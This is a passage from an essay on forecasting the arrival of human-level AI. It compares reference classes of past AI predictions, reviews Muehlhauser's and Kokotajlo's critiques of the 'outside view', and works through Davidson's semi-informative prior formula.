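These are minimum ratios, and they will keep rising until the events happen. Someone in 1962 who multiplied Good's predicted wait by 1.84, the largest ratio from the experiments, would have expected the explosion in 1991. A correction based on finished work allows for ordinary delays in tasks people know how to do, but not for the chance that the whole approach is wrong. The approaches of the 1960s did not lead to human-level AI.

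This is evidence for a much longer tail of late dates, but it doesn't justify applying a ratio of three or four to every forecast. People remember these predictions because they failed. Muehlhauser also thinks the predictions' reputation exaggerates how optimistic the field was. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, and Minsky insisted he never said it.

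Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI either, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in flexible physical work and face-to-face customer service. But that expectation does not rule out human-level AI, because a person can have a comparative advantage at a job that a machine does better, as long as the machine's advantage is even greater in other jobs.

Most early AI researchers published no date. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field predicted when computers would show adult human-level intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said between 20 and 50 years, and 42% said more than 50 years. The first two groups were too early.

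### Which past cases resemble AGI

The corrections so far borrow ratios from other kinds of work. A reference-class forecast would use past cases that resemble the forecast itself. The obvious classes include the early forecasts of human-level machines and more recent forecasts of what AI would be able to do, such as the 2022 forecast about Python and Coulom's 2014 forecast about Go.

| Reference class | Overrun ratios | "AGI in five years" becomes |
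|---|---|---|
| Early forecasts of human-level machines | 2.0 to 4.0 so far | 2036 to 2046 at the earliest |
| Recent forecasts of AI milestones | About 0.2 to 0.4 | 2027 to 2028 |

Both classes consist of AI researchers' forecasts about AI, but they imply corrections in opposite directions. The early forecasts concern the same goal as today's AGI forecasts, but researchers made them when computers were millions of times slower and the methods were different. The recent forecasts concern current methods but much narrower goals. Each class also has a selection problem. Famous failures dominate the early one, and the recent one leaves out overdue milestones, such as robots that fold laundry as well as a shop assistant can.

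Muehlhauser's review weakens the case for the first class. He tested the idea that AI has been repeatedly overhyped and that today's forecasts are therefore likely to be too optimistic. Optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and he found that few experts discussed it as a medium-term possibility afterwards. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs for narrow commercial tasks. The record on human-level AI is therefore closer to one episode of overoptimism than to a long series.

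He also found that about 70% of the 65 forecasts in the MIRI collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists from the 1990s, and the people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. He drew no strong conclusions from the collection because people searching other social networks might have found quite different forecasts.

Hanson's extrapolation from past progress, which put human-level AI centuries away, is another attempt at an outside view. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, has long objected to this way of reasoning about AI. He argues that much of what people call reference-class forecasting is only analogy. Superforecasters who extrapolate successfully may be extending a 20-year straight line by another five years, which is very different from choosing five historical events with the same outcome and assuming that a sixth will match.

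The choice of reference class can determine the forecast. Before the mid-2010s, no factory had mass-produced 16-nanometre chips, so they looked unlikely when classed with things that had never happened, but almost certain when classed with the smaller chips that engineers had planned to make. Defenders of the outside view reply that people are so bad at reasoning from the details that even a poor reference class is safer. The Edinburgh tram case supports them, but Flyvbjerg had 46 finished rail projects to use, and no AGI project has been finished.

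Kokotajlo takes a position between the two in his 2021 essay *Taboo "Outside View"*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk. He values reference classes but thinks people should stop using the term "outside view", because it has come to cover trend extrapolation, deference to experts, distrust of strange-sounding ideas and much else. He guesses that only about 20% of its uses involve a reference class, and complains that the other methods benefit from the good reputation of reference classes.

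One of Kokotajlo's examples is someone who thinks that things usually take longer than people expect, and so doubles the length of an AGI forecast without looking for data. This is the last step of the four-premise argument. Kokotajlo accepts that correcting for a bias by intuition can be reasonable, but this person has chosen the size of the correction by feel and has not considered biases in the other direction. By contrast, Kokotajlo gives the four reference classes that Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used to forecast transformative AI as an example of an outside view based on real data.

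Davidson's approach, which he calls a semi-informative prior, doesn't start from anyone's forecast. It treats each year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 as an attempt to build AGI that failed, and it uses other cases, such as earlier ambitious research goals, to choose the chance of success in the first year. Each failure then lowers the estimated chance for the next year. After n failed years, the chance of success within the next m years is:

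chance = m ÷ (1/p − 1 + n + m)

where p is the chance in the first year. Suppose p is 1 in 300. After 70 failed years, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 24 ÷ (299 + 70 + 24), or about 6%. If p is 1 in 100, the chance is 12%, and if it is 1 in 1,000, it is 2%. All three are far lower than the estimates of most current forecasters, but the formula is only a starting point for someone who has not yet looked at how AI is progressing. It counts 2026, when AI wrote most of Anthropic's code, as one more failed year, no different from 1957.
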